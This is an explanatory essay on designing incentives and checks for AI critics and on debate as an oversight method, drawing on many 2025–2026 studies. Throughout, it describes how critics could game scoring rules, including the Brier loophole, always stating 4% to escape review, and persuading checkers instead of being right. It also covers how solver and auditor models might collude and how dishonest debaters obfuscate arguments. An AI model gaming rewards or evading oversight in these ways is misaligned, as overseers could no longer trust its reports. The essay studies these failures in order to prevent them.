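The overseer's thresholds depend on p, the probability that a critique is right. The critic has usually examined the work more closely than the overseer has, so its estimate of p could help, provided the critic gains nothing by inflating or hiding it. A human critic might want a bounty or a good reputation. For a language model, the reward is usually a score in reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes high-scoring outputs more common. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, say that a model has an incentive to do something when training makes that behaviour more likely, whether or not the model reasons about rewards.

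### Paying for every hit or punishing every false alarm

Suppose a developer gives a critic one point for each correct critique and deducts nothing for wrong ones. Reporting a possible error can then only raise the critic's expected score, so the critic should report anything that has any chance of being an error. A critic that makes fifty guesses about a function and gets one right scores the same as a critic that reports only the real bug, but the overseer has to check fifty critiques instead of one.

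Now suppose the developer deducts a point for each false alarm and gives nothing for correct critiques. Every critique with p below 1 lowers the critic's expected score, so the critic does best by reporting nothing, which avoids all false alarms but misses every bug.

Chatbots have the same incentive to guess as the critic rewarded for every hit. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, looked at ten popular tests of language models and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". They prove that under such grading, admitting ignorance is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer.

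### Setting a confidence target

Their remedy is to tell the model how sure it has to be. The instructions state a confidence target, t, and the scoring makes it worthwhile to answer only above that target. Applied to a critic, the rule gives

- +1 for a correct critique
- −t/(1 − t) for a wrong one
- 0 for silence.

The expected score for speaking is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which simplifies to (p − t)/(1 − t). This is positive when p is above t and negative when p is below it. A wrong critique loses 1 point when the target t is 50%, 3 points when it is 75%, and 9 points when it is 90%.

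The stakes determine the target. If t is the minimum confidence in OpenAI's rule for its code reviewer, (V + A)/(S + A), the penalty is (V + A)/(S − V). This is the net loss from a wrong critique (checking cost plus false-alarm cost) divided by the net gain from a correct one (saving minus checking cost). In the example where the minimum was 21%, the penalty for a wrong critique should be about a quarter of a point. If the overseer will act on critiques without checking them, t is F/(L + F) and the penalty is F/L.

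High stakes often call for a higher target for answers but a lower one for critiques. A chatbot that is unsure about a drug dose can safely decline to give one, whereas a critic that is unsure about a flaw in an irreversible release does harm by staying silent. For the million-dollar release described earlier, the penalty would be 0.02 points if nobody could check the critique. A developer who copied a 90% target from a test of chatbot answers would suppress most of the doubtful warnings that the overseer of such a release needs.

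If the model followed a target stated in the prompt, one critic could also serve both a bank and a weekend project. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), four leading models of late 2025 answered 4,326 short factual questions after being told the penalty for a wrong answer. They declined to answer more often as the penalty rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9, all four still scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering.

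In one simple filter, the model answered twice and gave its answer only if the two versions agreed. When the instructions stated the scoring rule, this filter improved every model's score at every penalty. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score rose from 0.18 to 0.30. But if a critic finds real bugs only occasionally, the same filter could discard most of them. At o3's 8% success rate on Heelan's known ksmbd bug, two independent runs would both have found it less than 1% of the time.

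### Asking for a number instead

A critic that follows a target reveals only whether p is above t. An overseer who ignores critiques below 5%, checks those between 5% and 75%, and acts on the rest needs a finer estimate. The overseer can ask the critic to state a probability, q, and score it once the truth is known. The Brier score is the squared difference between q and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the critique was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. If a critique has a 30% chance of being right, the critic can expect the following:

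| Stated confidence | Score if right | Score if wrong | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

Under this rule, the critic does best by stating its actual confidence. If it believes its critique is right with probability p and states q, its expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Its statement affects only the second term, which is zero when q equals p. A scoring rule is called proper if honesty gives the best expected score in this way. Many natural rules aren't proper. If the penalty were the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome, instead of its square, a critic with 30% confidence would expect a penalty of 0.42 for stating 30% and 0.30 for stating 0%, so it would do better to claim certainty that its own critique was wrong.

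Targets and the Brier score are closely related. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) consider a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score. They prove that this reward equals twice the average score across all possible targets, if the model speaks whenever its stated confidence reaches the target and the rewards at each target t are multiplied by 1 − t. A critic that states one number is in effect deciding whether to speak at every target, before it knows which one the overseer will use.

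The Brier score alone is a bad reward for a model that chooses what to say. A critic could invent an absurd critique, give it a confidence of 0% and get a perfect score. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports something similar. A small Qwen model trained only on its Brier score reached an almost perfect 0.0001 on medium-difficulty questions while getting none of the answers right. It got 63% right when the reward was correctness minus the Brier score.

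Other scores can leave the loophole open even when correctness counts. Logarithmic loss is also proper, but it has no upper limit, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a model could score better by giving wrong answers with almost no confidence. If the model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right, correctness minus logarithmic loss gives an honest attempt an expected score of −0.31, but gives an answer the model knows and says is wrong about 0. With the Brier score in place of logarithmic loss, the honest attempt has an expected score of 0.09 and the deliberate error still scores 0.

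That reward would need one more change for a critic, because an honest critic earns p² on average per critique, which is tiny for a wild guess but never negative. The critic would label its guesses honestly but still submit too many for the overseer to handle. Subtracting t² from the reward for each critique would solve this, because the critic would then gain on average only from critiques with p above t. The amount subtracted doesn't depend on the confidence the critic states, so stating p honestly would still earn the highest average reward.

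All these rules require someone to find out whether the critique was right, but not every time. If the overseer checks a random tenth of critiques and multiplies those scores by ten, the expected reward is the same as if they had checked everything. The sample has to include critiques at every level of confidence. If the overseer checks and scores only critiques with stated confidence above 5%, a critic subject to a Brier penalty can avoid it by always stating 4%.

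The quality of the check matters too, because the critic learns to predict the verdict, which may differ from the truth. Suppose a check confirms 90% of correct critiques and 10% of wrong ones. A critic that is 90% sure of an error then does best by stating 82%, the chance that the check confirms its critique. Training may also favour critiques that persuade the checker over ones that are right.

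### Training models to state their confidence

The reward of correctness minus the Brier score comes from RLCR, a 2025 method that *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes as building on the theory of proper scoring rules. The model reasons about a question, answers it and states its confidence. He et al. trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model this way and compared it with the same model trained only to be correct. Both had the same accuracy, about 64% across eight benchmarks. The researchers then kept only the answers whose stated confidence reached a given target and measured how far accuracy fell short of it. The average shortfall was 2.5 percentage points with RLCR and 4.5 with ordinary training, which left the model insensitive to the target.

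The RLCR model stated its confidence only in steps of 10 points. That is too coarse for a critic of high-stakes work such as the irreversible release, where the overseer needs to distinguish a 1 in 500 chance from almost no chance. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by also using the confidence a model states about its reasoning.

RLEC, a method from He and colleagues, trains a model to follow a target stated in the prompt. An earlier attempt by Wu and colleagues failed because the model declined to answer equally often whatever the target was. He and colleagues trace this to a common training method that generates several responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by how spread out the rewards are. The division removes the information about the target. If half the responses are wrong and half decline to answer, the wrong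 ones end up with −1 and the others with +1, whether the penalty for a wrong answer was 1 or 9.

RLEC leaves out the division. Penalties at very high targets could then swamp the rest of the training, so RLEC also shrinks all the rewards at high targets, by more as training goes on. This scaling doesn't change when answering is worthwhile. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, a 4-billion-parameter model went from declining 19% of questions to declining 49%, and the accuracy of its remaining answers rose from 68% to 81%, which was still short of the 90% target. The larger model did better overall, with an average shortfall of 0.1 points. On one set of obscure factual questions, however, it missed the targets by an average of 37 points, about the same as with RLCR or ordinary training.

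Critiques can also be used for training. In *CritiCal*, Zong, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a small model answer 2,000 questions and state its confidence. GPT-4o then compared the model's reasoning with a reference solution and explained whether its confidence was too high or too low, and the small model learned to produce these explanations. For one Qwen model, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 23 to 18 points on factual questions that require several steps of reasoning. The gap barely changed on simpler factual questions and fell only from 61 to 59 points on altered maths problems. Asking models to reconsider their confidence, without training them, tended to worsen their calibration on factual questions.

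All of these experiments measured a model's confidence in its own answers. CritiCal used critiques for training, but it didn't test whether a model can accurately estimate how likely its critique of someone else's work is to be right. The results may not carry over to critiques, because people can disagree about whether a critique is correct, whereas a benchmark question has a reference answer. Planted bugs can also distort calibration, just as they inflate precision. A critic's stated 70% may be accurate on the code it was trained on and far too high for ordinary code.

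### The solver-auditor game

The rules so far treat the quality of the work as fixed. But the model that produces the work may also be in training, and a critic's behaviour can affect how many errors that model makes. Agarwal and colleagues study this as a game between a solver, which does the work, and an auditor, which acts as the critic. The auditor decides whether to send each answer for closer examination. In the basic version, the examination always reveals whether the answer is aligned, which for their coding task means correct.

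The auditor receives r_catch for catching a bad answer, loses r_fp for flagging a good one, and pays r_audit for every audit. If a is the probability that the solver's answer is good, an audit earns the auditor an average of

(1 − a) × r_catch − a × r_fp − r_audit.

The solver gets an extra benefit, Ω, from a bad answer. For example, training on human ratings may reward a persuasive answer that is wrong. If the auditor catches the bad answer, the solver receives r_M instead of the usual r_A.

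Neither side can settle on a fixed choice. If the solver is always good, audits are a waste and the auditor stops. If the auditor never audits, bad answers pay. The only equilibrium is mixed, meaning that each side randomises in a way that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing. The solver gives a good answer with probability

a = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp),

and the auditor audits with probability Ω/(r_A − r_M).

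Surprisingly, the solver makes more errors when the auditor is penalized more for false alarms. Suppose r_catch is 10, r_audit is 1, and r_fp, the penalty for a false alarm, is 2. The solver is then good 9/12 = 75% of the time. If the developer raises r_fp to 5 to reduce false alarms, that falls to 9/15 = 60%, and the error rate rises from 25% to 40%. With a larger penalty, the auditor needs to expect more errors before an audit is worthwhile, so the solver can make more of them before the auditor reacts.

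Punishing the solver more doesn't reduce errors in this equilibrium either. Suppose Ω is 1 and the solver loses 5 when caught, so the auditor examines 20% of answers. Doubling the punishment lowers that to 10%, but the solver's error rate stays the same because it depends only on the auditor's rewards. This result assumes the auditor examines answers only when doing so is worthwhile. With the original punishment, an overseer who insisted on examining 30% of answers, regardless of the auditor's rewards, would make errors unprofitable.

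#### Why the equilibrium is unstable

At the mixed equilibrium, each side does equally well whatever it chooses, so neither has a reason to return to its original strategy after a small change. If the solver starts making slightly more errors, the auditor gains by auditing more. The solver then does better by making fewer errors, which makes auditing less worthwhile, so the auditor audits less. Errors then become worthwhile again. Models that learn in small steps can repeat this cycle without settling.

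The developer wants good answers with no audits, but that outcome isn't an equilibrium. Agarwal and colleagues therefore propose changing the rewards during training to keep the two models near it. A controller picks a reward setting from a list, trains both models under it for a while, and measures the results on fresh problems. It then tends to pick the settings that have worked best recently, while still trying the others.

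The experiment used two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, one as a solver and one as an auditor. The solver wrote a Python program or declined, and the auditor wrote one test meant to expose a bug or stayed silent. The controller had eight reward settings, which differed in how they treated false alarms, misses and silence. Over 80 rounds under the controller, the share of all samples in which the solver submitted a wrong program fell from 62% to 29%. The best baseline, which trained the same two models under one fixed setting, ended at 60%. The reported 52% reduction is relative to this baseline.

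The solver achieved much of this by declining, and it chose well which problems to decline. When the experimenters forced it to attempt them, 86% of its programs failed, compared with 58% across all problems. But on a separate coding benchmark, it solved fewer problems overall than a model trained with simple right-or-wrong rewards. The auditor contributed less. It caught fewer errors than an auditor trained with right-or-wrong rewards, and the final solver did best when paired with an auditor from round 22. Each method also had only one training run. The experiment is decent evidence that adaptive rewards can teach a solver when to decline, but weak evidence that they produce a better critic.

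In the baseline with fixed rewards, the critic, called the auditor, gained 1 point for a catch, lost 1 for a false alarm, lost 2 for a malformed test, and lost nothing for staying silent about a faulty program. In a check partway through training, it stayed silent 99.7% of the time.

Training can also push a model to decline more often than the rewards justify. In another run, with no auditor, the solver received 1 point for a correct program, 0 for a wrong one and 0.1 for declining. To maximise its expected reward, it should have attempted any problem it had more than a 10% chance of solving, but it ended up declining 97.5% of the problems.

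### Reviewing work that the critic didn't flag

A silent critic is hard to detect if the overseer examines only flagged answers, because it never raises a false alarm and nobody discovers what it missed. Agarwal and colleagues propose sending a judge every flagged answer and a random share of the unflagged ones. The judge could be a person or a more expensive AI procedure. The random choice comes after the critic has decided, and neither the solver nor the critic knows which answers will be reviewed. If the judge finds an error in an unflagged answer, both lose points.

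Suppose a critic gains 1 point for a correct critique and loses 1 for a false alarm. It should then flag an error only when p, its probability that the error is real, is above 50%. Now suppose reviewers also check a random 5% of unflagged work and deduct 20 points for each missed error they find. Failing to flag a real error then loses the critic 0.05 × 20 = 1 point on average. The expected score is 2p − 1 for flagging and −p for staying silent, so the critic should flag when p is above one third. If the review rate were halved, the penalty would have to double to keep the same threshold.

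Random review can take a while to expose a silent critic when errors are rare. If 2% of changes have a bug and the critic flags nothing, the overseer needs about 150 random reviews for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If 20% have a bug, 14 reviews are enough. Each review also takes more work than checking a critique, because the overseer has to search the whole change.

The judge sees all the flagged answers but only a small share of the others, so errors are overrepresented among the reviewed answers. To correct for this at a 5% review rate, an estimate of overall quality has to count each reviewed answer that the critic didn't flag twenty times, which makes the estimate noisy when there are few reviews. Agarwal and colleagues add that nobody should record an unreviewed answer as correct.

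Random review gives every kind of error some chance of being exposed, but it doesn't guarantee that the incentive to make errors disappears. For that, the penalty must be large enough, and a bad answer must be more likely than a good one to receive a negative verdict. The second condition could fail if the critic mostly flags good answers and the judge also makes mistakes. The scheme remains a proposal. In the Qwen experiment, the developers didn't need to sample programs for review because ready-made tests could check every one.

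### When the critic has other interests

Points and penalties influence a critic only to the extent that nothing else matters more to it. A company that sells an AI reviewer may want customers to see plenty of findings. A contributor may want to delay a rival's change. Agarwal and colleagues also mention that a solver and an auditor may collude, in which case the auditor could keep quiet about errors it notices.

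Game theorists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and the listener can't verify it. Suppose the overseer checks every critique with a stated confidence above 5%, and the critic's vendor benefits from every check. The vendor then has a reason to make the critic state at least 6% confidence in every critique. The stated confidence no longer carries any information, so the overseer should ignore it and use the critic's precision on past work instead.

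Cheap talk can still be informative when interests partly agree. Suppose a vendor cares about missed bugs as much as the overseer does, but gives half as much weight to the effort of checking. The overseer wants to check when p is above 5%, and the vendor wants a check when p is above 2.5%. If the overseer took stated percentages literally, the vendor would report a 3% as 6% to get the check. But the vendor can honestly sort critiques into "worth checking" and "ignore". The overseer knows that the first group includes some critiques they would rather skip, but should still check every critique in it if their average p is above 5%. Such messages can carry more detail when the two sides' interests are closer.

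An overseer can use a critic's track record to correct for inflated confidence, as it can for claims of catastrophe. If only 30% of the critic's "90%" critiques have been right, the overseer can treat the next one as about 30% likely to be right. This works as long as critiques given with higher confidence are still right more often.

A dishonest critic can build a good track record with a hundred correct remarks about typos, then use it to hold up a release with a false alarm. Overseers should therefore keep separate records for trivial and serious critiques. A critic who can open a new account has little to lose from a bad record, and a new version of a model may behave differently from the one that earned the old record. Estimates of rare events are also slow to verify, since an overseer would need to check thousands of critiques marked "1 in 500" to learn whether that figure is accurate.

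A stake makes the critic risk money when it submits a report. Suppose a critic reporting the production bug described earlier can choose between two kinds of report. An ordinary report earns $95 if it is right and costs $5 if it is wrong, so it is worth making when p is above 5%. An urgent report earns $120 if it is right and costs $80 if it is wrong. That is $25 more than an ordinary report earns and $75 more than it costs, so the urgent report is the better choice only when p is above 75%. These percentages are the overseer's thresholds for checking and acting, so the overseer can tell which to do from the critic's choice of report, without the critic having to state a number.

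The overseer still has to learn the truth about some urgent reports later, or nobody would ever lose the $80. A language model has no money to lose, and once its training has ended, a fine can't change its behaviour. The company that provides the model has to put up the stake, because it can retrain or withdraw the model. The stake must also be large compared with what the critic could gain from a false report. If delaying a competitor's release is worth $10,000 to someone, an $80 stake won't stop them from making a false report. A $10,000 stake might, but it would also keep out a student who has found a real flaw and can't afford the deposit.

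## Making a critique cheaper to check

Honest confidence helps an overseer decide whether to check a critique, but it doesn't make the check any faster. Making checks cheaper means more critiques are worth checking. For the production bug, cutting the cost of a check from $50 to $5 means the overseer should check any critique that is between 0.5% and 97.5% likely to be right, instead of between 5% and 75%. For the trivial comment, a $50 check was never worthwhile, but a $5 check is worthwhile if the critique is between 25% and 75% likely to be right. A critic can lower the cost by attaching evidence, or the critic and the author can argue until only a small point is left for the overseer to judge.

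### Evidence that the overseer can run or look up

The right evidence depends on what the critique alleges. If a program misbehaves, the critic can write a test that fails. If a theorem is false, a counterexample is enough. If a paper misreports a source, the critic can quote the passage and say where it is. If a total is wrong, the critic can redo the sum. Some AI reviewers already gather evidence by running code, using computer algebra or retrieving related papers.

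*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a library for writing chatbots. A developer had added a check to reject badly formed button layouts. It looked at the first item of the first row before confirming that the rows were lists, and a human reviewer pointed out that the input [1] would crash it. The researchers turned this comment into a test that calls the function with [1] and requires the answer "False". The test fails on the original code and passes once someone fixes the bug. An overseer can run the test in seconds, without tracing through the code.

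The critique could still point to something harmless, for example if no other part of the program ever passes [1] to the function. So the overseer still has to read the test and decide whether they want the behaviour it requires. This is usually much quicker than looking for the bug, but a critic can also write a test that requires the wrong behaviour.

Evidence can also go out of date. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) examines tests meant to show that an author has fixed a problem. A passing test can mislead if it covers only part of the problem or if the code has changed since the test ran. The paper gives a method for deciding when an old result still holds, but the method works only for code that behaves the same way every time. Code that depends on the clock, random numbers or outside data needs a more cautious approach.

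### What a strict evidence rule would discard

An overseer with a long queue might discard every critique that comes without such evidence. Zhang and colleagues' data give a rough idea of how much this would remove. They started with 1,313 human review comments, and a language model judged 595 of them to be specific and verifiable. They turned 481 of those into tests that failed before the author's fix and passed after it. They then kept the 234 for which a coding agent could repair the code using only the reviewer's comment.

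Only 42 of the 234 tests run the code. The other 192 inspect its text, which can show whether the author made a particular change but not whether the change was needed. In one case, a reviewer wanted a database field with no length limit, so the test checks for that type of field. Claude Code noticed the same problem but suggested a higher limit, and the resulting code failed the test.

These numbers don't directly measure how many good critiques the rule would lose. The comments the researchers filtered out included questions and praise, which nobody would want to test. But the model that wrote the tests could see the author's eventual fix, which a critic of new code can't see.

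Some serious critiques would fail the rule. When o3 found the new race condition in ksmbd, it described an order of events that would trigger the bug but didn't supply a program to do so. Critics also usually can't write a failing test for a confusing design or hard-to-maintain code.

Whether the rule is worthwhile depends on how often the discarded critiques are right. With the stakes of the production bug, it is worthwhile only if fewer than 5% of them are right, the same c/L threshold as before. The overseer has to check a sample of the discarded critiques to estimate that percentage.

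A less drastic option is to let the evidence limit how much confidence the critic can claim. *PROBE* (2026), a study of the bugs that coding agents find, does this in its grading guide. A reviewer can claim high confidence only if it has tried to prove its own verdict wrong or if the lines it cites rule out any other conclusion. It must claim low confidence if the input that triggers the bug first passes through code it hasn't read, or if it isn't certain that a maintainer would consider the behaviour a bug. An overseer can then check poorly supported critiques last instead of discarding them.

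### Debate

When a critic can't supply decisive evidence, the author of the work, or a second model, can answer the critique. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems through a game of this kind:

1. Two AI debaters see the same question.
2. Each gives an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements.
4. A human judge reads the debate and decides who gave the most true, useful information.
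5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has no reply that it thinks would change the judge's mind. By then, the judge may only have to decide whether two weeks is soon enough, without comparing every possible destination.

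Irving and colleagues' central claim is that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. They say experiments must determine whether this is true in a particular setting, but they show how it could work with an example about prime numbers. Suppose Alice gives a false count of the primes below one million. She must also say how many are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong, so Bob picks a half whose count he knows is wrong, and Alice has to divide it again. After about 20 rounds, they are arguing about whether a single number is prime. The judge has only had to add up some counts and check that number.

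In theory, debate greatly extends what a judge can oversee. A judge who can only check one side's proof can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which includes working out who would win a game of Go with a limited number of turns. But this result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

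*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a debate about code might go. The critic claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The code's author traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. The critic disputes one step, a call to a library, and the author cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the live system uses a different version from the one documented. The overseer can look up the version number without understanding the rest of the change.

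That lookup settles the critique only if both sides have made their best arguments. An author who doesn't know the library well might fail to rebut a mistaken critique, and a critic might challenge the wrong step and lose even though the function is faulty.

### Obfuscated arguments

Debate also works poorly when a debater knows that an argument is wrong but can't find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano (2020) discovered this when people debated physics questions in front of human judges, and they call it the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*. The dishonest debater could often construct a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find.

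A debater can know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. For example, RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but finding its factors is extremely hard. A dishonest debater can argue that it has no prime factors by choosing some number X and claiming that there are none below X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't say which without knowing where a factor lies. Dividing the ranges further doesn't help.

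The dishonest debater can also attack a sound proof by saying that it probably contains a mistake somewhere. In both cases, the judge sees a long argument that one side trusts and the other doesn't, and neither side can point to a bad step. Checking steps at random doesn't help much, because if one of 1,000 steps is wrong, checking 20 finds it only 2% of the time.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that the RSA example itself would fool a judge, because a proof about a primality test looks very different from a claim about where the factors are. They could not find such a difference in the physics debates. There, the dishonest debater could choose a supporting claim that sounded reasonable but had about a 50% chance of being false if their answer was wrong, then defend it with another claim of the same kind. After doing this many times, the debater would probably have several false claims to argue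 from, without knowing which ones were false.

When an author defends faulty work with a very long argument, an experienced reviewer may be justifiably confident that the work is wrong without being able to show where. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they can write out an argument that a layperson could check. A rule that every critique must identify a precise error would exclude these justified judgments.

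One solution is to make the debaters write out the complete argument, as in an earlier protocol from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023). For a code change, the author would have to document why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible critique in advance. That loses much of the efficiency that made debate attractive.

### Prover-estimator debate

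The 2025 protocol lets a critic use probabilities instead of locating the error. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each smaller claim, and each combination of them, is to be true. Alice must then pick a claim and say whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She breaks that claim down again in the next round. In the last round, a human judges a small claim directly. Alice gains if she is right about Bob's error and loses if she is wrong.

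Suppose Alice makes ten claims, exactly one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that each is 90% likely to be true but that they can't all be true. Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low. If a judge checks it immediately, Alice gains 0.1 if the claim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false, so with nine of the ten claims true, she gains nothing on average. Bob has therefore defeated the argument without finding the error, because Alice doesn't know enough to improve on his probabilities.

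Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities like these without using much more computing power than Alice, if she makes only a few claims per round. The upper limit on his computation includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q claims, which is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten.

An honest Alice can win only if she can answer all the smaller questions correctly and her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts create only a small doubt about the conclusion. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. Lower values of ρ are better.

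For example, suppose the claim is that most studies find that a drug works, and two thirds of them do. Overturning the claim would require a quarter of the favourable studies to be wrong, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are. A proof with 1,000 steps that must all be right has a ρ of 1,000. Even if each step has only a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the proof could be certain to contain an error, because there might always be exactly one wrong step, equally likely to be any of the 1,000.

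Bob can defeat an unstable argument, even a correct one, by slightly lowering each probability. Each change is too small for Alice to gain much by exposing it, but together they make the conclusion look doubtful. The protocol therefore accepts more false alarms to avoid approving bad work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could instead give machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and use probabilities for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

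The paper's first version had an error in its definition of stability, which a July 2026 version corrects. The guarantees concern average rewards during training, so they don't ensure that a judge will decide any particular dispute correctly. The researchers leave experiments with language models to future work. For code, the idea would require an author to supply enough overlapping tests that the case for the change still holds if any one of them is in doubt.

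### An experiment with weak judges

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes how one team found in 2022 that debate didn't help people answer questions about a short story, while another found in 2023 that it did. In the 2023 experiment, the judges couldn't read the story, so debate may have helped mainly by giving them quotations from it.

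In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether debate still helps when the judge can see everything. They used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver must work out the rule that transforms one coloured grid into another. A stronger model proposed a solution and argued for it. A second copy of that model, the critic, chose whether to agree or disagree and gave its reasons. After two rounds of arguments, a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the judge also decided after hearing only the proposer, a set-up called consultancy.

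The main measure was macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores poorly. The last two columns, based on a review of transcripts, show how often the judge did its own checking when it reached a correct verdict.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Gain from debate | Own checking, consultancy | Own checking, debate |
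|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings, mainly because the share of wrong solutions that the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. The share of correct solutions that it rejected hardly changed. The gain for the first Qwen pairing fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. The small differences in the last two pairings could easily be due to chance.

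Elasky and colleagues think debate failed in those two pairings for two reasons. The critic was no better at recognising wrong solutions than the judge was alone, so it had little to contribute. The judges also tended to summarise the critic's arguments instead of checking them. This can't be a complete account of when debate works, because there were only five pairings and both problems occurred in the same two. The more capable models may just have been better at everything debate requires.

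Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. In the pairings where debate helped, the judge reached the same verdict 94–99% of the time when it saw only the solution and the opening statements. An overseer in a similar position can therefore ask for one independent critique and skip the replies. The result is weaker evidence about disputes that the overseer can't follow without help, since the successful judges could do much of the checking themselves. The scores also don't show whether the critic named the right error.

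### Do people check more when it is easier?

People also sometimes accept an AI's answer without checking it, which researchers call overreliance when the answer is wrong. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suggested that people do this partly because checking isn't worth the effort. They tested the idea in five studies with 731 participants, who chose which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route, which went through a wall whenever the answer was wrong.

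Highlighting the AI's route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide. It made no clear difference in the small and medium mazes, although the researchers had expected it to help in the medium ones too. When the AI instead gave its route as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right", participants relied on wrong answers about as much as when they saw no route. In a small exploratory study, the highlighted route turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

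A long written critique may be like the list of directions, since the overseer has to match each statement to the work. A critique that points to the exact line, or supplies a test that fails there, is closer to the highlighted route. But the maze routes always revealed the AI's mistakes, whereas a convincing explanation may hide the error in a wrong critique. *Is That Clear?* (2026) describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which a language model's explanations could make people rely on the model more, while links to sources helped them reject its wrong answers.

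Vasconcelos and colleagues also varied the stakes. Participants accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them 50 cents than when it earned them 1 cent. This fits the threshold model. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, accepting its answer unchecked loses at most 10 cents on average in the first case and a fifth of a cent in the second. Avoiding the smaller loss hardly justifies tracing a path through a large maze.

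Higher stakes don't remove the influence of AI advice. In the three studies in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who were paid for accuracy asked the AI for advice less often and gave more correct answers. But access to the AI still made them less willing to admit they didn't know, and payment didn't measurably weaken this effect. An overseer who sees a confident critique may similarly find it harder to leave the question open, even when they should.

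People who can easily check an answer don't necessarily do so where it is most needed. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions, a chatbot's answer to each, and a button that opened a web search. Half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Of the 199 people, 82 visited ordinary websites for every question and 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots more checked less. People were somewhat more likely to check when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but whether its answer was wrong made no detectable difference.

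Visiting more ordinary websites wasn't associated with more accurate answers either. One likely reason is that the researchers deliberately chose wrong answers that were common in search results, so a quick search could repeat the chatbot's mistake. Looking up a critique can fail in the same way if the critic and the overseer rely on the same faulty source.

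## Laboratory experiments on people who receive unreliable alarms

Experiments on alarms can show whether people check too rarely or check badly, because the experimenters can offer a check that is always right and count how often people use it. This is hard to tell when people check a chatbot's answer with a quick web search, which can repeat the chatbot's mistake. In the alarm experiments, participants watch over a simulated machine while doing other work, and an alarm goes off when an automatic detector registers a possible fault. The alarms come without an argument, so the experiments leave out much of what an overseer has to judge in a critique. But the experimenters can set the alarm's precision exactly, then compare what people do with what would earn them the most points.

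### A chemical plant with an unreliable alarm

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) describes four experiments in which 256 students ran a simulated chemical plant. One of their tasks was to work out how much of each chemical the plant needed and order it. Meanwhile, containers of finished product passed a control station at about six a minute. A detector showed a green light if a container seemed sound and a red light, the alarm, if it seemed faulty. The student then had five seconds to click "rework" or let the container pass.

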